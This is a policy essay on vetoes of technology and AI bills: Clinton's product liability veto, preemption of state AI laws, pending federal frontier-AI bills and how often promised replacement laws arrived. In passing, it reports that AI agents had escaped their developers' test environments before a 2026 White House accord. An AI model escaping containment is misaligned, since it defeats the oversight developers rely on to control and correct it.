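In 1996 President Bill Clinton vetoed a bill that would have limited lawsuits against the makers of defective products, partly because he thought it would make products more dangerous. On March 16 he wrote that he would veto the bill in its current form (Clinton, 1996, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Product Liability Legislation*). The Senate passed it five days later by 59 to 40, and the House followed on March 29 by 259 to 158, according to *In Brief* in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet.

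Groseclose and McCarty's theory fits this veto better than Cameron's, which attributes vetoes to uncertainty. Legislators knew Clinton would reject the bill, so uncertainty does not explain the veto. A Republican Congress sent the bill to a Democratic president in an election year, and some members probably wanted voters to see him reject it.

President Clinton vetoed the product liability bill on May 2, 1996. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Product Liability Legislation* (Clinton, 1996), he objected to its cap on punitive damages, which courts award to punish serious misconduct. He argued that the threat of such awards deters companies from selling dangerous products, and that lawsuits had forced defective contraceptive devices off the market. Supporters of liability for AI developers make the same argument about deterrence.

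He also opposed a change to the rule on shared responsibility. Suppose a jury awards $1 million for pain and suffering against two equally responsible companies, one of which is bankrupt. Under the traditional rule, the other company pays the whole amount. Under the bill, it would have paid $500,000 and the victim would not have received the rest.

Clinton's other main reason was that the bill intruded on state authority. It generally displaced state laws that were better for consumers but deferred to those that were better for manufacturers, which Clinton called a "one-way street of federalism". He accepted that the national problem justified some federal action, so he was objecting more to how the preemption favored manufacturers than to preemption itself.

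The House failed to override Clinton's veto of the 1996 bill. In 1998 he signed a narrower law protecting companies that supply materials for medical implants. He had called the similar protection in the 1996 bill "laudable", though he wanted it to exclude negligent suppliers.

### The defense bill that contained an AI law

On December 23, 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, which included the National AI Initiative Act. That act coordinated federal research on AI and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks.

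Trump's veto message, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), did not mention AI. He objected mainly that the bill did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. He also objected to renaming military bases, limits on withdrawing troops, and an amendment he thought would slow the spread of 5G wireless networks.

The House had passed the bill by 335 to 78 and the Senate by 84 to 13, according to Defense One (2020). Congress completed the override on January 1, 2021, the only one of Trump's first term. Congress had protected the act by attaching it to this bill, which members of both parties felt they had to pass. This method suits research programs and voluntary standards better than contested duties for companies, because party leaders have to agree on what goes into the bill. Four years after the override, Virginia's HB 2094 would have given credit to companies that followed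 the risk framework the act had called for.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. This is called express preemption. If Congress doesn't do this, a court can still find a state law preempted because Congress has regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, or because the state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if nobody can obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

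If Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a safety incident while New York still required a report within 72 hours, a company could obey both laws by meeting New York's deadline. That deadline would be invalid only if Congress had expressly preempted it or had intended a single national deadline.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no comparable federal duties to conflict with. Displacing these state laws would require either a new federal statute or a court ruling that they conflict with an existing one. Governors have seldom based a veto on preemption itself.

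### Opposing AI rules without a veto

A president can revoke an earlier president's executive order without Congress's approval, and because a revocation is not a veto, Congress cannot hold an override vote. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, led the government to seek reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold SB 1047 used. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The revocation did not change any state's law, but it weakened the argument that states could leave frontier AI regulation to the federal government.

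The administration then backed a moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI regulations for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, and on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The House version would have been binding preemption, and under it California could not have enforced most of SB 53 until 2035.

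On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to do part of this by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous", reviving the condition that the Senate had dropped.

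An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, executive director of EPIC, which campaigns against preemption, pointed this out within days. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

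States could also challenge the threat to withhold money. Congress can attach conditions to grants, as when it withheld highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. But the 2021 law that created the broadband program has no condition about AI regulation, so a state could argue that the president had invented one. A lawsuit takes time, though, and a legislature may prefer not to risk the money, as Virginia's apparently did.

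Other states were less cautious. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, often with narrower bills than those governors had vetoed. The order may have influenced what legislators proposed, but the vetoes had already given them a reason to write narrower bills.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced the law before a court could rule. Governor Polis signed the replacement, which is based on giving people notice, on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado legislators had been trying to change the 2024 law since 2025, and the lawsuits gave its opponents another advantage in those negotiations. Broadband Breakfast's account does not establish that the lawsuits caused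 the rewrite.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". In his December order, Trump had asked the commission to explain when a state law that makes companies alter truthful AI output conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC can use a policy statement to explain how it interprets that ban, but the statement doesn't bind the courts. It was still a proposal in late November.

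The White House also asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it would not have needed if its orders and agencies could displace state laws by themselves.

### The accord with AI companies

On September 29, 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their developers' test environments, the White House announced an executive order and an accord with leading AI companies. Trump said the accord included internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

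Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December the group had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2026.

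The accord does not override state laws, so a company that signed it must still obey SB 53. The administration can pressure a reluctant company in many ways, but the accord is easier to abandon than a statute because the next president could drop the policy on the first day in office.

### Preemption in the federal AI bills

Congress's proposals to displace state AI laws have become much narrower since the moratorium failed. The table shows how each would affect California's plan, recommended in November 2026, to require independent testing of AI models.

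| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on California's plan |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Blocked |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Probably blocked |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Largely blocked |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Allowed if more protective |

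Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft's preemption as limited to laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

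In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that it would set national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill left in place state laws that protect minors or govern businesses using AI, so California's chatbot law for children and many state rules on hiring software would probably have survived.

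Trahan's November 19 revision would create "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can go further. It would override only weaker state laws, which is the reverse of the one-way preemption Clinton rejected.

A federal floor is simple to apply when state and federal law differ only in strictness. It is harder to apply if, for example, a state requires reports within 72 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allows 15 days but covers every escape from a test. The state's deadline is more protective, but its definition of an incident is less protective. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the two methods might give different answers. Congress could avoid much of the litigation over this question by specifying which method to use.

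Two other serious bills appeared around the start of December. Hashim and colleagues note that neither would preempt stronger state laws, and nor would the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is looser and would set no binding federal safety standards.

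The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

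None of these bills has become law, and earlier ones made little progress. In September, senators from both parties were offering AI bills, including a "kill switch" bill from Republican John Kennedy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that there was no timetable for a vote on any of them. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of the House, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

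Trump's public remarks suggest he might veto a strict bill. In August he complained that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* (2026). In September he answered calls for guardrails by saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported. He did not threaten to veto a particular bill in either remark. Presidents usually make formal veto threats when a bill is close to a vote, and these bills have not been.

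Trump wants to eliminate state AI laws but can't do so by executive order, so he might accept a statute that imposed some federal safety duties if it also preempted those laws. He would gain much less from the revised FRONTIER Act, because California and New York could keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. This makes the bill more attractive to people who want strong state laws but also makes a veto more likely.

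## The recurring arguments and how well they hold up

If Trump vetoed a federal AI bill, he would probably give reasons that governors and earlier presidents have already used. The table sorts the objections in 21 vetoes into six kinds. It covers only vetoes of bills meant to reduce a risk, so it leaves out Beshear's vetoes in Kentucky and Clinton's product liability veto. A passing mention of another law does not count as an objection.

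| Bill | Innovation | Wrong target | Existing authority | Preemption | Constitution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance standards (US, 1986) | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Children's television (US, 1988) | | Yes | | | Yes | |
| SB 914, phone searches (California, 2011) | | | Yes | | | |
| SB 1434, location data (California, 2012) | | Yes | | | | |
| SB 467, stored messages (California, 2013) | | Yes | Yes | | | |
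| SB 980, genetic data (California, 2020) | | Yes | | | | |
| AB 316, driverless trucks (California, 2023) | | | Yes | | | |
| AB 2286, driverless trucks (California, 2024) | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| AB 3048, opt-out signal (California, 2024) | Yes | | | | | |
| AB 1949, minors' data (California, 2024) | | Yes | | | | |
| SB 1047, frontier AI (California, 2024) | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| H.121, privacy (Vermont, 2024) | Yes | | | | Yes | |
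| HB 2094, automated decisions (Virginia, 2025) | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| SB 7, automated management (California, 2025) | | Yes | Yes | | | |
| SB 11, AI impersonation (California, 2025) | | Yes | | | | |
| SB 274, plate readers (California, 2025) | | Yes | | | | Yes |
| SB 771, social media and civil rights (California, 2025) | | | Yes | | | |
| AB 1064, children's chatbots (California, 2025) | | Yes | | | | |
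| Health privacy (New York, 2025) | | Yes | | | | |
| AB 1542, data sales (California, 2026) | | Yes | | | | |
| A3411, AI warnings (New York, 2026) | | Yes | | | Yes | |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Brown's preference for leaving phone searches to the courts falls under "existing authority" here, and claims that a bill would hamper the police fall under "wrong target." Reagan's warning about appliance prices falls under "innovation," as do arguments about costs to companies.

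The most common objection, which executives raised in 13 of the 21 vetoes, was that the bill had the wrong target. They cited existing authority in eight vetoes, concerns about innovation in six, constitutional concerns in three and cost in one.

None of the 21 vetoes relied on preemption or on waiting for federal action. A reasonable version of the argument is that one national rule is cheaper to follow than 50, and that a state wastes money defending a law that courts will strike down. But a governor who makes this argument concedes power the state may want later. Newsom did the opposite when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that a California-only approach might be justified. Federal pressure has worked earlier in the process, as in Virginia, where Trump's threat to broadband money appears to have stalled bills before they reached the governor.

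### Harm to innovation

A new rule can cost a startup nearly as much as it costs a giant company, and investors who can't tell what the rule requires may invest elsewhere. The loss is easy to overlook because it consists of products that were never built. A governor could support the claim by showing that investment or product launches fell in a place with a similar law, compared with places without one.

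The executives offered little evidence of how the bills would cause economic harm. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In the Governor of Virginia's message on HB 2094, Youngkin wrote that the state had reached a goal of 10,000 new startups in 2024. Those figures show how much each state had to lose, but not how the bill would have caused a loss. Reagan did estimate the extra cost to appliance buyers, but left out their savings on electricity.

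In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Using venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019, they calculated how much investment in the EU changed after the law took effect, then subtracted the change in the United States. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that moved both markets equally, such as a worldwide boom.

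The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13.2%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0% and the amounts by 4.5%, but neither drop was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. New ventures and companies that depended on data lost the most. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the study covered 97,717 deals, that the loss of American investment was about $1.6 billion a year, and that the pullback eased over time.

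This is good evidence that a privacy law can reduce investment, but it doesn't show that Europe produced fewer useful inventions. The estimate may also be slightly too high, because money that left Europe could have gone to the American companies in the comparison. If investors moved ten of 100 European deals to an American market of 400, Europe would lose 10% of its deals, but the measured drop relative to American deals would be 12%. Part of the decline may even have been intended, since a privacy law is supposed to make it less profitable to build a business on other people's data. (Two of the four economists had support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group.)

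The study supports Youngkin's argument better than Newsom's, because new companies lost the most under the GDPR and HB 2094 had no exemption for small firms. SB 1047's main duties applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model, and few of those are new companies looking for a first investor.

The study also weakens a common reply to the innovation argument, that companies gain nothing by leaving a state whose law covers everyone doing business there. The GDPR likewise covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. American investors still put less money into startups based in Europe, perhaps because those startups depended more on European customers.

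Regulation can also encourage investment. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) finds that after the government closed several antitrust field offices in 2013, venture capitalists invested less in startups in the affected areas. Those startups also had fewer successful sales or stock listings and worse results on innovation. Investment fell more in industries dominated by a few companies, where startups have more to fear from powerful rivals.

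The effect of a rule on innovation depends partly on whom it restrains. The GDPR reduced investment in new companies that used personal data, while antitrust enforcement increased investment in new companies by restraining their rivals. Studies of those two policies are poor guides to the effect of SB 1047, which would have burdened the largest developers most but would not have stopped them from mistreating smaller competitors.

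It is too early to look for effects from most of the later laws. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act and in California's chatbot law for children don't start until 2027. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by three of the same economists, found that investment fell much less between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has not stopped AI development. Nine months after it took effect, Anthropic's chief executive and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. A smaller effect would be hard to detect because all the leading American developers must obey the law, so there is no obvious comparison group. SB 53 also requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so its record is weak evidence on whether the vetoed duties would have driven companies away. The clearest case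 of a company withdrawing a product was Character.AI's decision to bar minors, which came after lawsuits and a veto, when no statute required it.

### Wrong target

An objection to a bill's scope can mean either that the bill covers too little and misses some of the danger, or that it covers too much and burdens harmless products.

Suppose ten products are dangerous, and a bill covers eight of them along with four harmless ones. A veto leaves all ten dangerous products uncovered instead of two. Narrow coverage is therefore a reason to pass a second bill, and it justifies a veto only if signing the first bill would make the second less likely. The burden on the four harmless products does count in favor of a veto, but the governor has to weigh it against the protection from the eight dangerous products the bill covers.

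Newsom complained that SB 1047 was both too narrow and too broad. Both complaints can be true if a bill uses a poor test for danger, although Wiener treated them as contradictory. Widening or narrowing such a bill would fix one problem and worsen the other, so it needs a better test. Newsom did not propose one, and he later signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold.

He made the same two complaints about SB 7. HR Dive quotes him as saying that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on users of harmless tools, yet "fails to directly address incidents of misuse". This time, Newsom signed a later version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, according to WilmerHale. It keeps SB 7's rule that employers can't rely solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. He signed it even though CalChamber complained that it had "overly broad definitions or undefined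 standards", much as he had complained about SB 7.

Newsom's only objection to SB 11 was that part of it might do too little. The bill would have updated California's impersonation laws to account for AI and required tools that can imitate a real person to link to a warning about legal liability. In the California Senate's file of vetoes, Newsom praised the bill's aims but doubted that a warning would be "sufficient to dissuade wrongdoers". He cited no evidence about how impersonators respond to warnings. Even if he was right, legislators could have removed the warning requirement and kept the rest.

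Complaints that a bill covers too much are most useful when the governor names what it should leave out. Newsom named COVID-19 tests when he vetoed the genetic privacy bill, and legislators exempted them a year later. His objection to AB 1064, that it might become a total ban, was less precise than the example opponents had given. In the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, an industry coalition argued that a company would be liable if its chatbot gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a child whose eating disorder was unknown. CCIA, which led the coalition, also complained of "unreasonable knowledge standards" when it asked for a veto (CCIA, 2025). The "reasonable measures" standard in SB 1119, the later law, deals with this problem.

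### Existing authority

An agency that already has the necessary powers can act without waiting for a new law and change its rules as it learns. A new law may also conflict with existing ones. In its letter on HB 2094, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the general case that lawmakers should rely on existing laws and add new ones only where those fall short. The best evidence for this argument would be an agency that has used its powers well, or victims who have won cases under existing law.

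Officials usually did have the authority to act without a new law, but they did not always use it as the bill's supporters hoped. California's DMV wrote rules that allow driverless trucks, which AB 316 would have prevented. The US Supreme Court protected phones from warrantless searches, but later than SB 914 would have. Reagan had the weakest case, because a court had already thrown out his energy department's decisions against appliance standards.

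In 2025 Newsom wanted to see how the privacy agency's new rules worked before he accepted a law like SB 7. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that Newsom described some uses of AI by employers as only "partially covered" by those rules, without elaborating. He signed SB 947 three months before employers had to comply with the rules on automated decisions, so he cannot have learned from their results.

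Politics may explain why Newsom stopped waiting. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had presented him with nine AI bills, of which he signed seven, and had said his decisions would affect their support for a presidential campaign.

SB 771 would have made social media companies liable when their algorithms spread content that violated certain civil rights laws. Newsom called it "premature" and wrote that the first step should be to determine whether existing civil rights laws were enough. That order is sensible, but he did not ask any agency to study the question. Without such a study, the answer depends on someone suing a platform under the existing laws, which could take years.

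This objection deserves more trust when the executive names an agency, a rule and a date.

### Constitutional defects

A law protects nobody if courts block it, and defending it costs money. Losing can also set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. The obvious evidence that courts will block a law is a ruling on a similar one.

When Scott vetoed Vermont's privacy bill, a court had already ruled against California's design code for children, and an appeals court later upheld part of that ruling. Reagan's prediction about children's television has held up less well. The 1990 law kept the license review he considered unconstitutional, and no court has struck it down. Hochul's objection to AI warnings was also weak, because courts usually let states require factual notices about a company's own product.

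Even a well-founded objection may apply to only part of a bill. After courts blocked part of its design code, California replaced the code with AB 226, which WilmerHale describes as similar but stricter. An executive can also leave a legal question to the courts instead of vetoing the bill, as Bush did with children's television. That makes sense when most of the bill is clearly valid and could survive if a court struck down the rest, but a veto is easier to justify when the doubtful provision is central to the bill.

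### Cost

Micheli found that 30% of Newsom's 2024 vetoes were based on budget concerns. Only one of the 21 technology vetoes was, probably because these bills put most of their costs on companies. Inslee's partial veto in Washington was also based on cost.

The cost objection is that public money is limited, so even a good program may have to wait. To check it, a reader can ask who estimated the cost and what the estimate covers. Newsom gave no figure for the random audits in SB 274. Official estimates put the state's own costs for HB 2094 and AB 1542 at only two or three new employees each. The large figures quoted in these debates were for costs to companies, and most came from opponents or had no clear source, as with the $30 million for HB 2094.

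Budget objections are usually the easiest to resolve. Legislators can find the money, charge the companies a fee or drop the expensive part. Removing the audits from SB 274 would have met Newsom's objection to the cost, but not his objections about policing.

### A short test for any veto message

To judge an objection, it helps to ask whether a redraft would fix the problem while keeping the bill's main purpose, whether the executive offered that redraft, and whether the same executive later accepted the disputed feature in another bill.

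| Bill | Would a redraft cure the objection? | Did the executive offer one? | Did the executive accept the feature later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 980, genetic data | Yes, by exempting disease tests | Yes, told agencies to help write it | No, SB 41 exempts the tests |
| SB 467, stored messages | Yes, by changing the notice rule | No | Yes, SB 178 requires notice |
| SB 1047, frontier AI | Partly, with a better trigger | Promised to work on legislation, without details | Yes, SB 53 has the same compute threshold |
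| AB 2286, driverless trucks | No, the human operator was the purpose | Says he offered amendments, but did not describe them | No |
| AB 1064, children's chatbots | Yes, by requiring reasonable measures | Promised a bill, without wording | No, SB 1119 changed the standard |
| HB 2094, automated decisions | Partly, by exempting small firms | No | No |
| SB 7, automated management | Yes, by limiting notices and restrictions | No, preferred to wait for new rules | Partly, SB 947 bars firing by software alone |

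Readers can tell on the day of the veto whether a redraft would resolve the executive's objection and whether the executive has offered one. If both are true, legislators have good reason to take the objection at face value. SB 980 is the clearest example. If a redraft would work but the executive doesn't offer one, the stated objection may not be the main one.

In 2025 Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 without proposing changes, but he returned another bill, on AI-based tools, with amendments. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, the amendments clarified the role of a human decision-maker and removed a requirement that people be able to challenge the use of the tools. Youngkin was therefore willing to amend an AI bill he could accept, which suggests that he objected to HB 2094's whole approach, including for large companies.

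Offers also vary in how much guidance they give legislators. When Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill on metal shredders, he identified the missing definitions and told the author which department to work with. After he vetoed AB 1064, Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that it was unclear what changes would satisfy him and that his office had not responded to a request for comment. He intended to sign another bill, but legislators had to work out the wording without a public draft from him.

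The third question takes longer to answer. If the answer is yes, the later signature shows that the disputed feature was not enough by itself to make a bill unacceptable, but it does not prove that the executive was insincere. Brown accepted notice to suspects in 2015 after the main police groups had dropped their opposition, and Newsom accepted limits on automated firing under pressure from unions. Each may have changed his mind or responded to different political conditions.

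## Whether the promised replacements arrived

Gavin Newsom made all the definite promises of a replacement in these cases. Six of them, made alongside four vetoes, can be checked, and the state fulfilled five. But most of the vetoed bills that later became law in some form did so without any promise from the executive.

### The promises and the dates

The table lists Newsom's promises alongside other vetoes that led to a successor law. It leaves out vetoes with neither a promise nor a successor law, such as Youngkin's veto of HB 2094. The months run from the veto to the signing, adoption or publication of what followed.

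| Bill and veto date | Promise | What followed | Months | Main duties that survived | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance standards (US), Nov. 1986 | None | 1987 law | 4 | Initial standards and scheduled updates | No promise |
| Children's television (US), Nov. 1988 | None | 1990 law | About 24 | Advertising limits, license review | No promise |
| SB 914, Oct. 2011 | None | SB 178 | 48 | Warrant to search a phone | No promise |
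| SB 1434, Sept. 2012 | None | SB 178 | 36 | Warrant for location data | No promise |
| SB 467, 2013 | None | SB 178 | About 24 | Warrant for messages, notice to the target | No promise |
| SB 980, Sept. 2020 | A new bill | SB 41 | 12 | Consent, deletion, destruction of samples | Delivered |
| AB 316, Sept. 2023 | DMV rules | Rules of April 2026 | 31 | Human operator, but only in the first stage of testing | Delivered |
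| AB 316, Sept. 2023 | Recommendations on jobs | Apparently nothing | None | None | Not delivered |
| H.121 (Vermont), June 2024 | None | Children's design code | 12 | Children's code only | No promise |
| AB 3048, Sept. 2024 | None | AB 566 | 13 | Opt-out signal in browsers, not in phone systems | No promise |
| SB 1047, Sept. 2024 | Expert report | Report of June 2025 | 9 | Does not apply | Delivered |
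| SB 1047, Sept. 2024 | Work on legislation | SB 53 | 12 | Safety plan and incident reports, without audits, shutdown or reasonable care | Delivered |
| SB 7, Oct. 2025 | None | SB 947 | 12 | No firing by software alone | No promise |
| AB 1064, Oct. 2025 | A bill in 2026 | SB 1119 | 11 | Protection from similar harms, under a looser standard | Delivered |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly 12 months after he vetoed SB 1047. The truck rules of April 28, 2026, came about 31 months after the veto of AB 316 on September 22, 2023. Brown signed SB 178 on October 8, 2015, a day short of 48 months after he vetoed SB 914 on October 9, 2011.

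Five of California's replacements took between 11 and 13 months, mainly because of the legislative calendar. The Legislature sends the governor most of its bills at the end of the summer, so even if legislators rewrite a vetoed bill immediately, the new version reaches him about a year after the veto. The protections take effect later. Most of SB 1119's duties, for example, begin in July 2027, 21 months after the veto of AB 1064.

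Eleven of the 21 vetoed bills compared in the previous section have had a successor law, counting SB 178 as the successor to three of them. A promise of legislation preceded the successor law in only three of those 11 cases.

### Which promises were kept

Newsom promised a bill on genetic data and another on children's chatbots, and signed each about a year after promising it. Promises of a bill on a particular subject are fairly easy to keep, because the legislators who wrote the vetoed bill usually want to pass another and the governor has already told them some of what to change.

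The truck rules took more than twice as long, even though the DMV answers to the governor and needed no vote in the Legislature. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*, the department published draft rules on August 30, 2024, 11 months after the veto, and a revised version for public comment eight months after that. Those 19 months were mostly spent on drafting. The last 12 months included a public hearing and two more rounds of comment. California Globe reported that Newsom had promised "a transparent, public process", so much of that final year went to doing what he had promised.

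Only one of the two promised studies appears to have been delivered. The expert group on frontier AI published its report in nine months. The labor agency apparently produced no recommendations on truck drivers' jobs, although Newsom had told it to do the work in 2024. The AI group had three prominent leaders, and legislators were waiting to use its report in a bill. Newsom named no one to lead the jobs study, and the Teamsters, who had the most reason to demand it, were campaigning for a second bill to keep human drivers in trucks. These differences may explain why only one study was delivered, but two studies are too few to show it.

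Newsom's offer to work with the Legislature on frontier AI was so general that a few meetings might have fulfilled it. It counts as delivered because a law, SB 53, followed. But Newsom also wrote that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors", and SB 53's fines are small for the companies that face them. If that statement is read as part of the promise, the promise was only partly delivered.

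It is unclear whether the state kept two smaller promises made the same day, to assess AI risks to water and communications systems and to arrange talks about AI in the workplace.

Newsom made three promises of legislation and kept all three. This is weak evidence about governors in general, because a governor who kept such promises only half the time would still keep three in a row one time in eight. Newsom's party also controlled the legislature, which made agreement easier.

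### How often vetoed bills come back

Research on presidents suggests that most vetoed bills do not return. In *The Presidential Veto*, which draws on data about 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992, Cameron reports that Congress often revised the most consequential bills after a veto and passed them again. For lesser bills, he writes, "a veto is generally a fatal event", because time for debate and votes is scarce.

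Cameron's essay gives no overall rate at which Congress re-passed vetoed bills, but Grantome, a database of grants, has a summary of a 1993 research project that allows a rough estimate. The researchers planned to study about 150 bills in "veto chains", meaning bills that Congress passed again after a veto. They also planned to sample 400 vetoed bills, which they described as about 55% of all vetoes since 1946, implying a total of about 727. If the 150 were all vetoed bills that Congress later re-passed, the rate was about 21%. If the 150 also include the replacement bills, with two bills to a chain, the rate was about 10%.

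These were only planning figures. Many of the 727 bills were private bills benefiting a single named person, so the rate for bills of public importance was probably higher.

If Congress passes a vetoed bill again, the president can veto it again. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* identifies 12 cases, from Eisenhower's presidency through Clinton's, in which the same president vetoed two bills on very similar subjects.

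When legislators pass a vetoed bill again, it is usually weaker. Wikisum's *Cameron*, unsigned notes by graduate students on Cameron's book, reports that Congress made some concession in 80% of re-passed bills. The notes carry a warning not to rely on them, but the figure is consistent with Cameron's own description of how Congress bargains after a veto.

Gilmour's main finding, that few vetoes were in real doubt when Congress passed the bill, suggests caution in applying any of these rates to California. He studied six Congresses between 1987 and 2001, all facing a president of the other party, and read newspaper stories from the time each bill passed to see whether reporters expected a veto. Of 78 vetoes that were not minor, 30 had looked certain, the president had threatened another 17, and 13 had been in real doubt. To check the method, Gilmour looked at 86 important bills that became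 law and found that reporters had called none of them sure to be vetoed.

If Congress often passes bills to embarrass the president, it has less reason to write replacements the president would accept. State legislators have less reason to embarrass a governor of their own party, yet Colorado and California, both run by Democrats, had the highest veto rates in the 2025–2026 sessions, according to MultiState.

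Whether a vetoed bill counts as revived also depends on which years a researcher includes. Gilmour lists the children's television bill among those "vetoed and not revived", but Congress passed much the same bill in 1990, after Reagan had left office.

Figures for governors are scarcer. CalMatters' *Zombie bills* counted at least 80 bills in 2025 that resembled ones Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed, out of more than 2,000 introduced. The true number is probably higher, because the count relied on the Legislature's bill analyses, which do not always mention earlier vetoes. The count does not show how many of these bills became law. Dividing it by the 189 vetoes of 2024 would not give the share of vetoed bills that came back either, because some of the 80 resembled bills vetoed in earlier years.

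Fox and Hounds Daily's *What Brown Vetoed but Newsom Signed or Vetoed as Well* (2019) counts 88 bills that legislators sent Newsom in his first year as governor after Brown had vetoed earlier versions. Newsom signed 66 of them, or 75%, compared with 83.5% of all the bills he received that year. Brown vetoed bills on public banks and on unions for child care workers in 2011, and Newsom signed versions of both eight years later. The count omits every bill that legislators gave up on or that died before reaching Newsom, so 75% is much higher than the chance that a vetoed bill eventually becomes law.

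### Why the famous cases look better than average

The 21 vetoed bills had eleven successors, a far higher rate than the presidential figures suggest. Much of the difference probably comes from which vetoes people remember. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, calls most vetoes "quite obscure events" and finds that Congress rarely tries to override vetoes of unimportant bills. A bill such as SB 1047 attracts reporters, lobbyists and donors. Their interest gives legislators a reason to try again and makes the veto more likely to appear in a study of vetoes.

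Suppose a governor vetoes 189 bills in a year, as Newsom did in 2024. Suppose also that ten of them are famous, and eight of those return and become law, but only 18 of the other 179 do. Someone who studied only the famous bills would find that 80% became law, while the rate for all the vetoed bills would be 14% (26 of 189).

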